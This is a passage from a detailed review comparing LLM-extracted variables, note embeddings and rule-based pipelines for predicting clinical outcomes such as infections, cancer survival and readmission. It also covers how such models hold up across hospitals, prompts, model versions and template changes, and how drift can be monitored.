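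Boag and colleagues argued in the same year that success on one clinical prediction reveals little about what else a representation of a note contains, so they also tested representations on plain facts such as gender. Likewise, a poor result for an embedding on one task doesn't prove that the information is missing from it, because the classifier may have been unable to detect it.

### Infections after 29,980 operations

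*Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records* reports a much larger phenotyping test, covering 29,980 operations at two University of Washington hospitals. Of these operations, 1,206 (4%) led to an infection of the wound or the operated area. The team tested its models on a fifth of the operations, which included about 240 infections. Every model in the table except the first also used structured data, such as white blood cell counts, temperature and antibiotics.

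| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Notes only, processed by a published rule-based pipeline | 0.43 |
| Structured data only | 0.54 |
| Structured data and word counts | 0.62 |
| Structured data and counts of 200 disease and chemical concepts | 0.63 |
| Structured data and sentences containing such concepts, as ClinicalBERT vectors | 0.63 |
| Structured data and the same sentences, as word vectors | 0.64 |
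| Structured data and short summaries of the notes, as word vectors | 0.68 |

The pipeline scored poorly partly because it had no structured data and the team did not adapt its rules to local notes. The row with concept counts is the fairer test of extraction. These counts scored within 0.01 of the whole-sentence vectors, so keeping the wording around each concept added almost nothing.

Summaries helped more. The language model Llama 3 cut notes averaging 1,772 words to at most 100 words each, and was instructed to emphasise signs of infection and antibiotic treatment. The summaries are prose rather than named variables, but like LLM-extracted variables, they depend on someone writing down what to look for. To find 90% of the infections, staff would have to read 2.9 charts for each one found using these summaries, compared with 3.8 using concept counts. Adding the timing of laboratory values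 and temperatures reduced the 2.9 to 2.6.

The paper's margins of error are narrow, often 0.01 or less, because they only measure how results vary between training runs. Scores would vary more with other patients, so the gain from summaries is less certain than it looks. But the gain is consistent with an older paper on prognosis, *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, which found that selected parts of the notes predicted outcomes better than all the notes together.

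*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 perspective article, contrasts phenotyping (identifying a current condition) with prognosis (predicting a future outcome). It describes a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was built on 218,715 hospital episodes and drew 73% of its predictors from notes. The system had an AUROC of 0.95 and raised 39.6% fewer false alarms than the best rule-based alternative. When other researchers reduced notes to one score for how positive or negative they sounded, the score added almost nothing to a standard severity score for predicting death weeks later. The article attributes the difference to the target, because a condition present now is easier to find in text than a future death. That is probably part of the explanation, but the sepsis system also used many clinical facts, while the other model took only a tone score from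 the notes.

### Eleven recurrences of prostate cancer

The most striking result for named variables in prognosis comes from a very small study, *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025). It presented SNOW, a system in which several language model agents, each with its own instructions, build the variables. The first reads the notes and proposes variables that might predict the outcome and are not already in the structured data. A second extracts their values for each patient. A third compares a sample of the values with the notes and decides whether to keep the variable, drop it, clean up its values or extract it again with better instructions. This repeats until the third agent keeps or drops the variable. Another agent writes code for variables that combine others, such as the highest value across several regions of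 the prostate.

The team first used SNOW to predict whether blood tests would show prostate cancer returning in 147 men within five years of their treatment at Stanford. The comparison was demanding because oncologists and data scientists had worked for about a year to define variables for the same men and extract most of them by hand. The extraction was hard to automate because the biopsy reports differed in their layouts, units and names for the regions, and some gave the length of the cancer in a tissue sample without the percentage the team wanted.

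In the revised version of the study, SNOW's variables had an AUROC of 0.767 and the hand-made ones 0.762. Both did better than structured data alone. SNOW also did better than six kinds of embedding, and better than variables that a language model extracted under clinicians' guidance. SNOW took 12 hours, including 5 hours of clinicians' time. The team estimates that the manual version took about 48 times as much expert effort, which implies roughly 240 hours.

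Only 11 of the 147 men had a recurrence, so the exact ranking of the approaches means little. Each recurrence accounts for one eleventh of the pairs used to compute the AUROC, so moving one from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower its AUROC by 0.09. In the first version of the paper, the gap between SNOW and structured data was 0.07, and the hand-made variables were slightly ahead of SNOW, at 0.771 against 0.761. The claim that SNOW matches experts is plausible, but this group of patients is too small to establish it.

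The second test is more informative because it had enough patients to give some confidence in the result. The team ran SNOW, without adapting it, on 2,084 MIMIC-IV patients who had heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly. SNOW had an AUROC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year, again doing better than both the structured data and the embeddings.

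### Survival in lung and colon cancer

*Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of LLM-extracted variables and embeddings for prognosis. The study used pre-treatment notes and discharge reports for 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer at the university hospital in Essen, Germany. During follow-up, 996 of the lung cancer patients and 510 of the colon cancer patients died.

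For the extracted variables, Llama 4 Scout, a language model with 109 billion parameters, listed each patient's other diseases and where the cancer had spread. It also answered seven yes-or-no questions, for example about pain, breathlessness and impaired mobility, and scored physical condition and likelihood of survival from 0 to 100. For the embeddings, a much smaller model, BGE-M3, turned the same texts into vectors of 1,024 numbers, which the team reduced to 30. In both approaches, a random survival forest made predictions from the variables or the vectors, along with the tumour's stage, the patient's age and sex and, for lung cancer, the tumour type. The team trained and tested each model ten times, dividing the patients differently each time.

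| Input | C-index, lung cancer | C-index, colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage only | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Stage, age, sex and tumour type | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The same and embeddings | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The same and LLM-extracted variables | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For lung cancer, the difference of 0.03 between variables and embeddings was significant (p = 0.014), though the p-value is probably slightly too low because the ten rounds shared most of their training patients. For colon cancer, the difference of 0.02 was not significant (p = 0.275), and neither was the embeddings' gain over the basic model. The variables also gave the most accurate risk predictions in both groups on the integrated Brier score, which reflects calibration as well as ranking.

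The comparison favours the variables in two ways. The first is that the team reduced each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 30 using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between patients, whether or not they predict survival. If most of the variation reflects the report's type or length, the first 30 combinations will capture that well but may lose a remark about a patient's frailty.

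The second is the survival score, which is the language model's own prediction from the notes and which the forest can use as an input. In the colon group, this score and the score for physical condition were the most influential inputs after stage and age, and in the lung group they ranked third and fourth. The result therefore favours a large language model's judgement combined with the facts it extracts. A test without the two scores would show how well the facts predict on their own.

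The embeddings contained some of the same information. Kiermeyer and colleagues trained simple models to recover known facts from the vectors, much as Boag and colleagues had done with older representations. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. In the lung group, the models scored 0.76 for the patient's sex, 0.69 for pain and 0.66 for breathlessness. The scores for pain and breathlessness somewhat understate what the embeddings contain, because the reference answers came from Llama 4 Scout, which makes mistakes. The reference answers for sex came from the structured record. A score of 0.76 is low for sex, since German notes refer to it constantly and a facts-first method would hardly ever get it wrong.

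### When the form depends on the information

Some kinds of information may be more useful for prediction in a table and others as an embedding. Cui, Swingle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings*, using data from 256 patients with head injuries, 58 of whom later developed epilepsy. Most of the data were structured, such as scan findings, laboratory values and whether the patient had a seizure in the first week. For the embeddings, the team used templates to turn these fields into sentences such as "Had seizure within 7 days of injury" and added surgeons' and radiologists' reports where they existed. It then grouped the text into six topics, computed a vector for each and reduced the vectors to 16 numbers per patient.

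The table of extracted variables had an AUROC of 0.891, the embeddings 0.888, and the two combined 0.887. A fourth version used only one form for each topic. Scan findings, laboratory values and Glasgow Coma Scale scores were table columns, while the hospital course, imaging reports, medical history and demographics were embeddings. This version reached 0.892. Scores varied by about 0.04 between test groups, so the four results are effectively equal.

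Storing numbers separately from embedded text still makes sense. An embedding model processes "EF 20%" and "EF 55%" as fragments of text, and their vectors may be quite similar even though the patients are not. A column containing 20 or 55 preserves the difference exactly. For the invented note, this suggests storing the ejection fraction (EF) as a number even if a hospital embeds the rest. But when templates produced most of the hospital-course text, its embeddings reveal little about clinicians' free prose.

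How the text was embedded mattered more than the choice between table and vector. When the team put all six topics into one paragraph and computed a single vector, AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.838. Separate vectors kept the laboratory values from diluting the information about seizures and surgery. But someone had to choose the six topics first, which is some of the work that embeddings are supposed to save.

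The team also asked general language models for each patient's risk without training them on the outcomes. Gemini 3 Fast had an AUROC of 0.871, close to the trained models, but Gemini 3 Pro had only 0.785. GPT-5.2 had 0.589, or 0.808 in its reasoning mode. Each model received all 256 patients in a single file, which may have hurt some more than others, and stronger models have been released since.

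*Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,243 patients at the University of Washington who had a breathing tube removed (extubation). Extubation failed for 647 of them, meaning that they died or needed the ventilator again within seven days. The respiratory therapists' notes contain details that the structured record lacks, such as how strongly a patient coughs and how much phlegm there is, both of which affect the risk of failure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned these details into variables, and the team used nine of them.

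Adding variables extracted from the notes to vital signs, laboratory values, ventilator settings and medication raised the AUROC of a logistic regression from 0.733 to 0.752. The margin of error was about 0.05 either way, so the gain could be due to chance. If it is real, the model would raise about five fewer false alarms per 100 patients while catching 74% of the failures. Many patients' notes contained little information on these variables. For example, cough strength appeared in the notes of only 11% of patients.

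Gradient boosting, a more flexible method, had an AUROC of 0.671 with or without the notes. It fit the training patients better than the regression did (0.782 against 0.712) but did worse on new patients. Chaiken and colleagues did not test embeddings, but they regard named variables as easier to interpret than embeddings and less expressive.

### Suicide risk among US veterans

*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings with counts of words and word pairs, but did not test extracted variables. It used the notes of 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide and 22,657 who did not. Each veteran who died was matched with about five controls from the same facility who had similar risk scores from REACH-VET, the model the Department of Veterans Affairs already uses to find patients at high risk. The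 study excluded notes from the last six days before death so that the text would not describe the crisis or the death itself.

The study matched controls to cases on the existing risk score, so both groups looked about equally at risk in the structured data. It therefore measures what the notes add to REACH-VET, and its AUROCs are lower than they would be in a comparison with average patients.

The team split the patients into three risk groups and used notes from the last 30, 90 or 270 days. For each of the nine combinations, it tested three encoders pretrained largely on MIMIC-III notes: BioClinicalBERT, Clinical Longformer and Clinical BigBird. It left the encoders unchanged and trained boosted trees on their 768-dimensional vectors.

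With text alone, AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The best of the three encoders beat word counts in seven of the nine combinations, tied in one and lost in one. This comparison favors the encoders, because the highest of three scores is partly due to luck. BigBird, the encoder that did best most often, beat word counts in five combinations, tied in one and lost in three. The standard errors were 0.015 to 0.035, larger than most of the differences.

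Adding 61 structured variables, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and service use, raised the AUROCs to between 0.65 and 0.75. With these variables added, word counts scored highest at 0.751, and embeddings scored 0.748. The team reported no model that used structured variables alone, so it is unknown how much the notes contributed to these higher scores.

### Why the number of patients matters

Named variables did well in the studies with few events, partly because an embedding gives a classifier hundreds of chances to fit noise. Suppose that all 768 numbers in an embedding were noise. Among 11 men whose cancer returned and 136 whose cancer didn't, the number that best separated the two groups by chance would typically have an AUROC of about 0.80. That is higher than SNOW's 0.767, but the number wouldn't help predict recurrence in new patients. The best of 20 noise variables would typically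 reach 0.69 in this group.

The same calculation for other studies shows that the problem shrinks quickly. The calculation treats each outcome as a yes or no and assumes that the numbers in an embedding vary independently. In real embeddings they are correlated, so the figures would be somewhat lower.

| Patients | With the outcome | Best of 20 noise variables, AUROC | Best of 768 noise numbers, AUROC |
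|---|---|---|---|
| 147 (prostate cancer) | 11 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 256 (epilepsy) | 58 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 2,708 (lung cancer) | 996 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 392,336 (readmission, NYUTron) | about 43,000 | 0.503 | 0.505 |

A classifier trained on the 147 men can't reliably separate numbers that predict the outcome from numbers that match it by chance. With 768 numbers per patient and only 147 patients, a logistic regression can usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the outcomes are shuffled. Developers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights or by compressing the vector first, as the Essen and epilepsy teams did. Compression leaves fewer numbers that could match the outcome by chance, but it can also remove useful signal, as it did in Essen.

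Named variables avoid much of the problem because choosing them draws on knowledge from outside the data. Oncologists already knew that the amount of cancer in a biopsy predicts recurrence, and a language model that proposes variables has been trained on the kind of medical literature they read. The 11 recurrences are therefore needed only to estimate roughly how much weight to give tumour volume, not to establish that it matters. Even so, 11 events are very few. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events per variable, which would allow just one variable.

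With many labelled patients, a model can learn from the data what experts would otherwise have to supply, and it can find predictors that nobody listed. NYUTron, for example, predicted better than a model using four structured items only when it had more than 1,000 labelled notes. CHiLL and ClinStructor, the two systems compared with models trained on the raw text, both predicted less well than those models on MIMIC-III. In the CHiLL tests, word counts did about as well as a fine-tuned Clinical BERT, so the raw text seems to have done better there because it contained more information, and a more sophisticated model added little.

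A model needs fewer patients when the answer is written plainly in the notes. Gehrmann and colleagues had only 126 obese patients in all, but their network identified nearly all of those in the test set, because a phrase or two in a summary is usually enough to show that a patient is obese. Notes contain no such phrase for readmission, so a model has to combine many weak hints and needs thousands of examples to learn how to weigh them.

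A large sample does not help much if the encoder stays frozen. The veterans study had 27,241 patients, but its embeddings predicted barely better than word counts. The Essen embeddings predicted less well than the extracted variables, although nearly 1,000 of the lung cancer patients had died, which is ample for fitting a model to 30 numbers. In both studies the encoder had compressed the notes before anyone specified an outcome, and adding patients can't restore information the embeddings left out.

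### Frozen vectors and older models

Most of the evidence against embeddings therefore concerns their weaker form, in which the encoder is not trained on the outcome. The Essen, epilepsy and veterans' vectors, and those compared with SNOW, were all of this kind. Levy and colleagues explain that the secure computers where they had to keep the notes lacked the capacity for fine-tuning, and they present their results as a baseline. Their three encoders are also several years old. Better encoders alone may not improve predictions much when there are few patients. Cui and colleagues tried eleven, including recent general models with up to 8 billion parameters, and all had AUROCs between 0.875 and 0.890, with the largest model doing worst.

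The extraction methods tested have also been weak. The 2018 study used cTAKES codes without measurements, the infection study used rules written by others, and the extubation study used a small language model that was already old when the paper appeared. Stronger models should extract variables more accurately and may also be better at proposing them.

A proper test of the strongest case for embeddings would need tens of thousands of patients. It would compare a model fine-tuned on their complete notes with one that uses variables a current language model extracted from the same notes. K and colleagues came closest to this test with ClinStructor, where the raw notes gave slightly better predictions.

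## What happens when notes, hospitals or software change

Most of the studies compared so far trained and tested their models on notes from one hospital and one period. In use, a model receives notes written later by other people, often with different templates, and suppliers sometimes replace the software it depends on. These changes can reduce the accuracy of every approach, but the approaches differ in how the loss appears and how soon people can notice it.

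### How notes change

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, while templates had supplied the remaining 36%. A hospital that edits its templates can therefore change a large part of its notes overnight without any change in its patients.

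If a new form changed "EF 20%" in the invented note to "LV function: 20%", the pipeline would leave its ejection fraction column empty, while the embedding model would still return a plausible risk, perhaps 26% instead of 30%. A large language model extracting the ejection fraction would probably still answer "20%". But if the form also had an unticked box for chest pain, the language model might record "no" under one set of instructions and "not documented" under another.

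Hospitals also store notes differently. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (2025) applied its tool at two other American health systems, each of which used different record software with its own text structure.

### Rules and taggers in other hospitals

*GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested EdIE-R, a rule-based system that labels brain scan reports for 24 findings, such as types of stroke and tumour. The test used 2,431 reports from five Scottish health boards, the regional bodies of the National Health Service.

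| Health board | Reports | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fife | 108 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lothian | 143 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Grampian | 521 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Greater Glasgow and Clyde | 1,009 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Tayside | 650 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

EdIE-R's developers wrote its rules using reports from Lothian and refined them on reports from Tayside. The system does worst on reports from Tayside and best on reports from Fife, which the developers never used. So a hospital that contributes data to a system's development isn't guaranteed good results.

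The rules' sensitivity was above 0.9 everywhere, but the number of false alarms varied. In Tayside, EdIE-R reported about 16% more findings than the annotators (sensitivity of 0.93 divided by precision of 0.80), so someone watching for a falling count would have missed the problem. The true sensitivity may be lower than the table shows, because the annotators corrected EdIE-R's output instead of starting from blank reports and may have overlooked some of the findings it missed.

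Accuracy also varied with age. Positive predictive value was 0.90 for patients over 70 and 0.70 for those under 50, possibly because radiologists hedge more about strokes in younger people. A hospital that starts to scan more young patients could get more false alarms even if its rules and templates stayed the same.

Trained taggers tend to fail by missing things. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, trained taggers on 1,413 notes, 1,292 of them from UT Physicians, a group of clinics in Texas. They tested the taggers on notes from the 2010 competition, which they had kept out of training. The taggers had to find names of problems, tests and treatments, and link each name to its modifiers, such as a negation, a dose or a date. The table shows F1 scores for exact matches.

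| Task and model | UT Physicians | Competition notes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names, BERT | 0.921 | 0.798 |
| Finding names, Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.932 | 0.872 |
| Linking modifiers, BERT | 0.898 | 0.703 |
| Linking modifiers, Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.937 | 0.744 |

The larger model kept more of its accuracy on names but ran up to 28 times slower. Both models lost about 0.19 on modifiers. For the invented note, this suggests that a tagger in a new hospital would find "chest pain" more often than it would correctly attach "denies" to it, and missing the denial would record the symptom as present. Some of the competition notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the 25 MIMIC-III notes in the training data, so the loss at a truly new hospital could be larger.

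*TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) tested software that removes names, dates and other identifiers from notes, and found that rules and taggers fail differently. When a tagger trained on Stanford notes was tested on notes from another institution, its sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.77, while its positive predictive value barely changed (0.89 and 0.87). Its sensitivity for hospital names fell from 0.79 to 0.39, perhaps because it had learned the names of local facilities. Handwritten patterns found only 42% of the identifiers at Stanford, but they still found 39% at the other institution, and nearly everything they marked was correct. Clinical findings may behave differently, because phone numbers and dates vary much less in format.

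The number of identifiers the tagger marks does not show how many it misses. It would mark about 7 per note at Stanford and about 18 at the other institution, because the notes there contain nearly three times as many identifiers. Yet it misses 23% of the identifiers at the other institution. A count is informative only when compared with earlier counts from the same hospital, so a new site first needs a sample of hand-checked notes.

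### Whole-text models in other hospitals

Models that use the whole text can pick up local habits too. Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, studied a model that detects self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. Its developers trained it at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where 1.4% of 399,111 notes described self-harm. The study measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score the share of positive notes. The model scored 0.85 in Melbourne and 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a rural area in the same state.

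Patients at the two hospitals had harmed themselves in similar ways, mostly by overdose, but the notes described the self-harm differently. Of the 637 three-word phrases most useful for detecting self-harm in Melbourne, only 136 were also among the most useful at Latrobe. "Biba" ("brought in by ambulance") was useful only at Latrobe, where notes also mentioned the police more often. Phrases about social stress were useful only in Melbourne, which has a mental health team in its emergency department.

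This model counted words and phrases. Chen and colleagues consider it plausible that an embedding model that gives similar vectors to "biba" and "arrived by ambulance" might lose less, but they didn't test this.

The evidence on fine-tuned language models comes mainly from NYUTron, a model pretrained on NYU Langone's notes. Jiang and colleagues tested its readmission predictions on a random tenth of the notes from the training period, January 2011 to May 2021, and the AUROC was 0.841. On notes from the following seven months, it was 0.802. The AUROC in the live run was 0.787, so the random test overestimated live performance much more than the later test did.

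The gap of 0.039 probably overstates the effect of time alone. The pretraining data included most of the readmission notes, so NYUTron had very likely already processed most of the randomly chosen test notes, though without their outcomes. That may have made them easier than unseen notes. The test on later notes is still the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

The team also compared two of the system's hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. They pretrained the model on notes from Manhattan, from Brooklyn or from all sites, then fine-tuned each version separately on readmissions from each hospital. Wherever the pretraining notes came from, the AUROC at a hospital was higher after fine-tuning on its own discharges than on the other's. Pretraining on all sites worked best for both. Moving to an unrelated hospital is probably harder, since Manhattan and Brooklyn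 belong to one health system, although the team reports that local fine-tuning also adapted NYUTron to data from another system. A fine-tuning run took six hours on eight graphics processors, but a small hospital would find it harder to supply the labelled discharges than the computing.

NYUTron's accuracy also differed between departments and between patient groups, and it fluctuated from month to month. A single AUROC for the whole hospital would not show these differences. Jiang and colleagues call the possible causes very complex and leave them to later work. With a list of named variables, one could at least check whether some variable was missing more often in the departments where accuracy was lower.

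### How much of the hospital an embedding contains

Embeddings can contain a good deal of information about where a record comes from. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, trained models on three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. A simple classifier using only the embeddings could identify a patient's hospital 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the training method. The standard model's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.819 at the fourth hospital system, and its calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.055.

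When Zhang and Li trained the model to make the hospital hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy at identifying it dropped to 40% and the AUROC at the fourth hospital rose to 0.842. They used structured and multimodal data, not clinical notes. Notes may well reveal the hospital even more easily, since each hospital has its own templates.

In *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise each patient's intensive-care measurements in plain English, then an embedding model to turn the summary into a vector. At one hospital, a classifier trained on local vectors predicted death with an AUROC of 0.89, while classifiers trained at either of two other sites reached 0.72 there. Three simpler methods that used the measurements as hourly grids fell to 0.50 in the same transfer, which is no better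 than guessing.

The method starts from measurements, not notes. Summaries helped partly because they replaced each site's variable names and units with ordinary medical language. Notes are already in medical language, so summaries of them would have to remove templates and local abbreviations instead, and the experiment didn't test whether they would.

### A different prompt or a different model

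The variables that a large language model extracts can change even when the notes stay the same. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to measure how much they change. The schema had 17 flags, such as acute kidney injury, each with the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented", and a list of 47 reasons for admission from which the model had to pick the main one.

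Murin wrote three prompts for this schema. One described the task in prose, another told the model to quote the evidence before answering, and a third was a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models from March 2026, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, processed the same 1,500 summaries with each prompt. With random variation turned off, any difference in their output came from the prompt or the model.

The main reason for admission was the least stable result.

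| What changed | Summaries whose main admission reason changed |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, GPT-5.4 | 11–12% |
| Prompt only, GPT-5.4 nano | 26–32% |
| Model only | 46–48% |

The figures for the smaller model in the middle row come from a larger sample of 6,500 summaries. Most of the instability involved vague, catch-all categories such as "other", which received 44% of the smaller model's labels and 26% of the larger model's.

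Murin measured agreement on the flags with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, but individual flags changed much more. Kappa was lower with the larger model for about half of the flags, falling by about 0.40 for acute kidney injury and 0.38 for a palliative care consultation. It rose by 0.42 for cognitive impairment and 0.36 for financial hardship.

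Only 2% of the disagreements between prompts were "yes" against "no", while 69% were "no" against "not documented". When Murin merged those last two answers, kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. A researcher who only needs to know who had kidney injury can therefore merge them and get much more stable data, but merging won't work for one who needs to know whether a doctor considered and excluded it. The agreement may also be somewhat overstated, because Murin had revised the questionnaire prompt to bring it closer to the other two before the main tests.

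Murin had no human answers to compare with, so the study measures stability, not accuracy. It also didn't test how the changes affect later analyses, but the effect can be large. On the same 1,500 summaries, the small model labeled 0.3% of admissions as fractures and the large model labeled 2.9%. A hospital that switched from the small model to the large one in July would see fractures rise almost tenfold in its monthly admissions plot, even if its patients hadn't changed.

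A new model version can also change a prediction by recording "no" where the old version recorded "not documented". In the made-up readmission formula used earlier, the invented patient's total of −0.5 gave a risk of 38%. Suppose the formula also added 0.4 when smoking is "not documented", because hurried notes tend to go with worse outcomes. The patient's note doesn't mention smoking, so his risk would be 48%. If a new model version recorded his smoking as "no", the risk would return to 38%, although he and his note had not changed.

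Murin recommends keeping the model version fixed, or running a model on the hospital's own computers, and repeating the agreement checks whenever the model changes. Embeddings need the same care because entry 212 of a new model version's vector has no relation to entry 212 of the old one. Developers have to embed the old notes again and retrain the classifier. If the new vectors have the same length as the old ones, the software can feed them to the old classifier without raising an error and return meaningless risk estimates.

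### Removing copied and templated text

If templates and copying cause much of the trouble, removing templated and copied text before any model receives it might help all the approaches. Cahoon and colleagues' tool, TRACE, does this in two steps. Epic, a widely used record system, logs which templates and earlier notes a clinician drew on for each note. TRACE first compares the note with those sources and marks matching passages of at least 50 characters. It then looks for passages that occur in the notes of more than five patients, which it treats as templates, or more than once for the same patient, which it treats as copies. It deletes the templates and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage.

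In the complete records of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47% of the text. Two physicians judged that clinicians had typed at most 7% of the characters in the template passages it marked. The team then compared the original and shortened notes on variable extraction with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on prediction with gradient boosting, which used embeddings of each patient's most recent notes.

| Task | Text removed | Change after removal |
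|---|---|---|
| Extraction, 13 variables, liver transplant patients | 24% | F1 +0.004 |
| Extraction, 7 variables, births | 31% | F1 −0.009 |
| Embeddings, severe bleeding after birth | 31% | AUROC +0.005 |
| Embeddings, readmission, Stanford | 30% | AUROC 0.000 |
| Embeddings, readmission, MIMIC-III | 12% | AUROC −0.003 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. MIMIC-III lost less text because it has no log of which text was templated or copied. The embedding results are not very surprising, since removing 30% of a note raises any remaining remark's share of the note by less than half, for example from 0.3% to 0.4%.

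Cleaning the notes changed the balance of errors. For readmission at Stanford, the odds of flagging a patient who returned rose by 25%, but the odds of correctly ruling out a patient who did not return fell by 23%. A specificity of 80%, for example, would fall to about 75%. For bleeding after birth, the shift went the other way. The AUROC does not show these shifts, so a hospital that starts cleaning its notes should recheck its cut-off.

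Cahoon and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each version of the notes. Their results show that a model can do as well with the shortened notes as with the originals. They don't show whether a model trained on the originals would still work well if the hospital began to shorten its notes. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that models trained on notes without templates should transfer better between hospitals, which is sensible, but they haven't yet tested this.

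### Alarms

Alex and colleagues advise hospitals to validate software on local notes before using it and to monitor it afterwards. What a hospital can easily monitor depends on whether the software uses text embeddings or extracted variables.

| Approach | Simple alarm | What the alarm misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction pipeline | Share of notes in which the pipeline finds each variable, by week and department | Errors that leave the share unchanged |
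| Variables filled in by a large language model | The same shares, plus a fixed set of notes to process again after every change of prompt or model | New wording that the fixed set doesn't contain |
| Note embedding or end-to-end model | Share of patients flagged; a test of whether this month's vectors differ from last year's | What changed, and whether it matters |

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes a week and 300 of them give an ejection fraction. The weekly count would usually vary by chance between about 270 and 330. If the cardiology department, which writes a third of those 300 notes, adopts the form with "LV function", the count drops to about 200 in the first week. The alarm identifies the variable, a breakdown by department shows where the change happened, and adding one line to the search pattern fixes it. Rare findings are harder to monitor, because a variable that appears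 three times a week on average will be absent by chance in about one week in 20.

When every report follows one template, the software can react at once instead of waiting for weekly counts. *Who labels best?* (2026) describes a workflow for CT reports on pulmonary embolism that tries rules first and also uses a language model. The workflow did better than either method alone, and an audit of 400 values that the rules had accepted found no confirmed errors. All the reports came from one hospital network and used one template, which is close to the best case for rules.

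Embeddings can trigger alarms too, but testing each entry separately produces too many false ones. With 768 entries and the usual 5% threshold, about 38 would raise an alarm every month even if nothing had changed. It is better to train a classifier to distinguish this month's vectors from last year's. If its AUROC on held-out notes stays near 0.5, it has detected no shift. If the AUROC reaches 0.8, the vectors have changed, but the cause could be a new template or a bad flu season. To find out which, somebody has to read the notes that the classifier scores as most typical of the new month.

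Monitoring note length can also give warning of a change, whatever the approach. NYUTron used only the first 512 tokens of a note, so a template that puts a longer block of standard text at the top would push clinical information out of its input, while the model would keep producing predictions as usual.

Checking directly whether predictions remain accurate requires outcomes, which take 30 days to observe for readmission and a year for death within a year. Monthly estimates of accuracy are also noisy. NYU Langone had roughly 7,300 discharges and 800 readmissions a month during the live run, which gives a monthly AUROC a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so some of the monthly fluctuation that Jiang and colleagues saw may be chance. In a department with a tenth of the discharges, the margin is about 0.06, which is larger than the gap between NYUTron's results on randomly selected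 notes and on later ones.

Outcomes become harder to interpret once a hospital acts on the predictions. If a nurse's call keeps a flagged patient from returning, that patient counts as a false alarm, so preventing the return lowers the AUROC.

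## Signals in notes that nobody named

A note records the patient's condition and also what the writer thought and did. In the invented note, "?PE" is a suspicion, "started heparin" is a decision, and "not managing at home" is a judgement that another clinician might have worded differently or left out. A model that processes the whole text can use all of these, as well as habits of style that the writer never meant to convey.

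### The doctor's worry

Supporters of whole-text models count it as an advantage that these models can use signals nobody has defined as variables. Doctors notice things that have no field in the record, and some of these reach the note only as an opinion. Craig, Arias and Gillman (2017), in *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes*, trained a small neural network on discharge notes from 141,226 stays at a Florida hospital. They designed it so that they could trace each learned feature back to three-word phrases, and one feature responded to clinicians' opinions that the prognosis was poor. The network predicted unplanned readmission with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for models using length of stay, urgency of admission, other diseases and earlier emergency visits. Adding those variables to the text did not raise the AUROC.

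Critics object that a prediction based on a doctor's own worry gives that doctor no new information, as when NYUTron assigned its highest risks to readmissions the doctors had already planned. This objection is weaker when the prediction is for someone who will never read the notes, such as a manager planning beds. A more serious objection is that doctors may not worry equally about all patients or write about them in the same way.

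### Decisions that give away the answer

Leakage is information in the input that would not be available at prediction time, or that gives away the answer. Whether "started heparin" counts as leakage depends on the task. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns of pulmonary embolism before doctors suspect it. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have an embolism, and doctors have already started heparin for 40 of them and for 60 patients without one. A model that only looks for the word "heparin" would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 94% and an AUROC of 0.87, but it would find none of the ten embolisms that the doctors missed, which are the ones the hospital wants it to find. If the task is to predict death within a year, the same word is a legitimate input, because the treatment is already known when the software processes the note.

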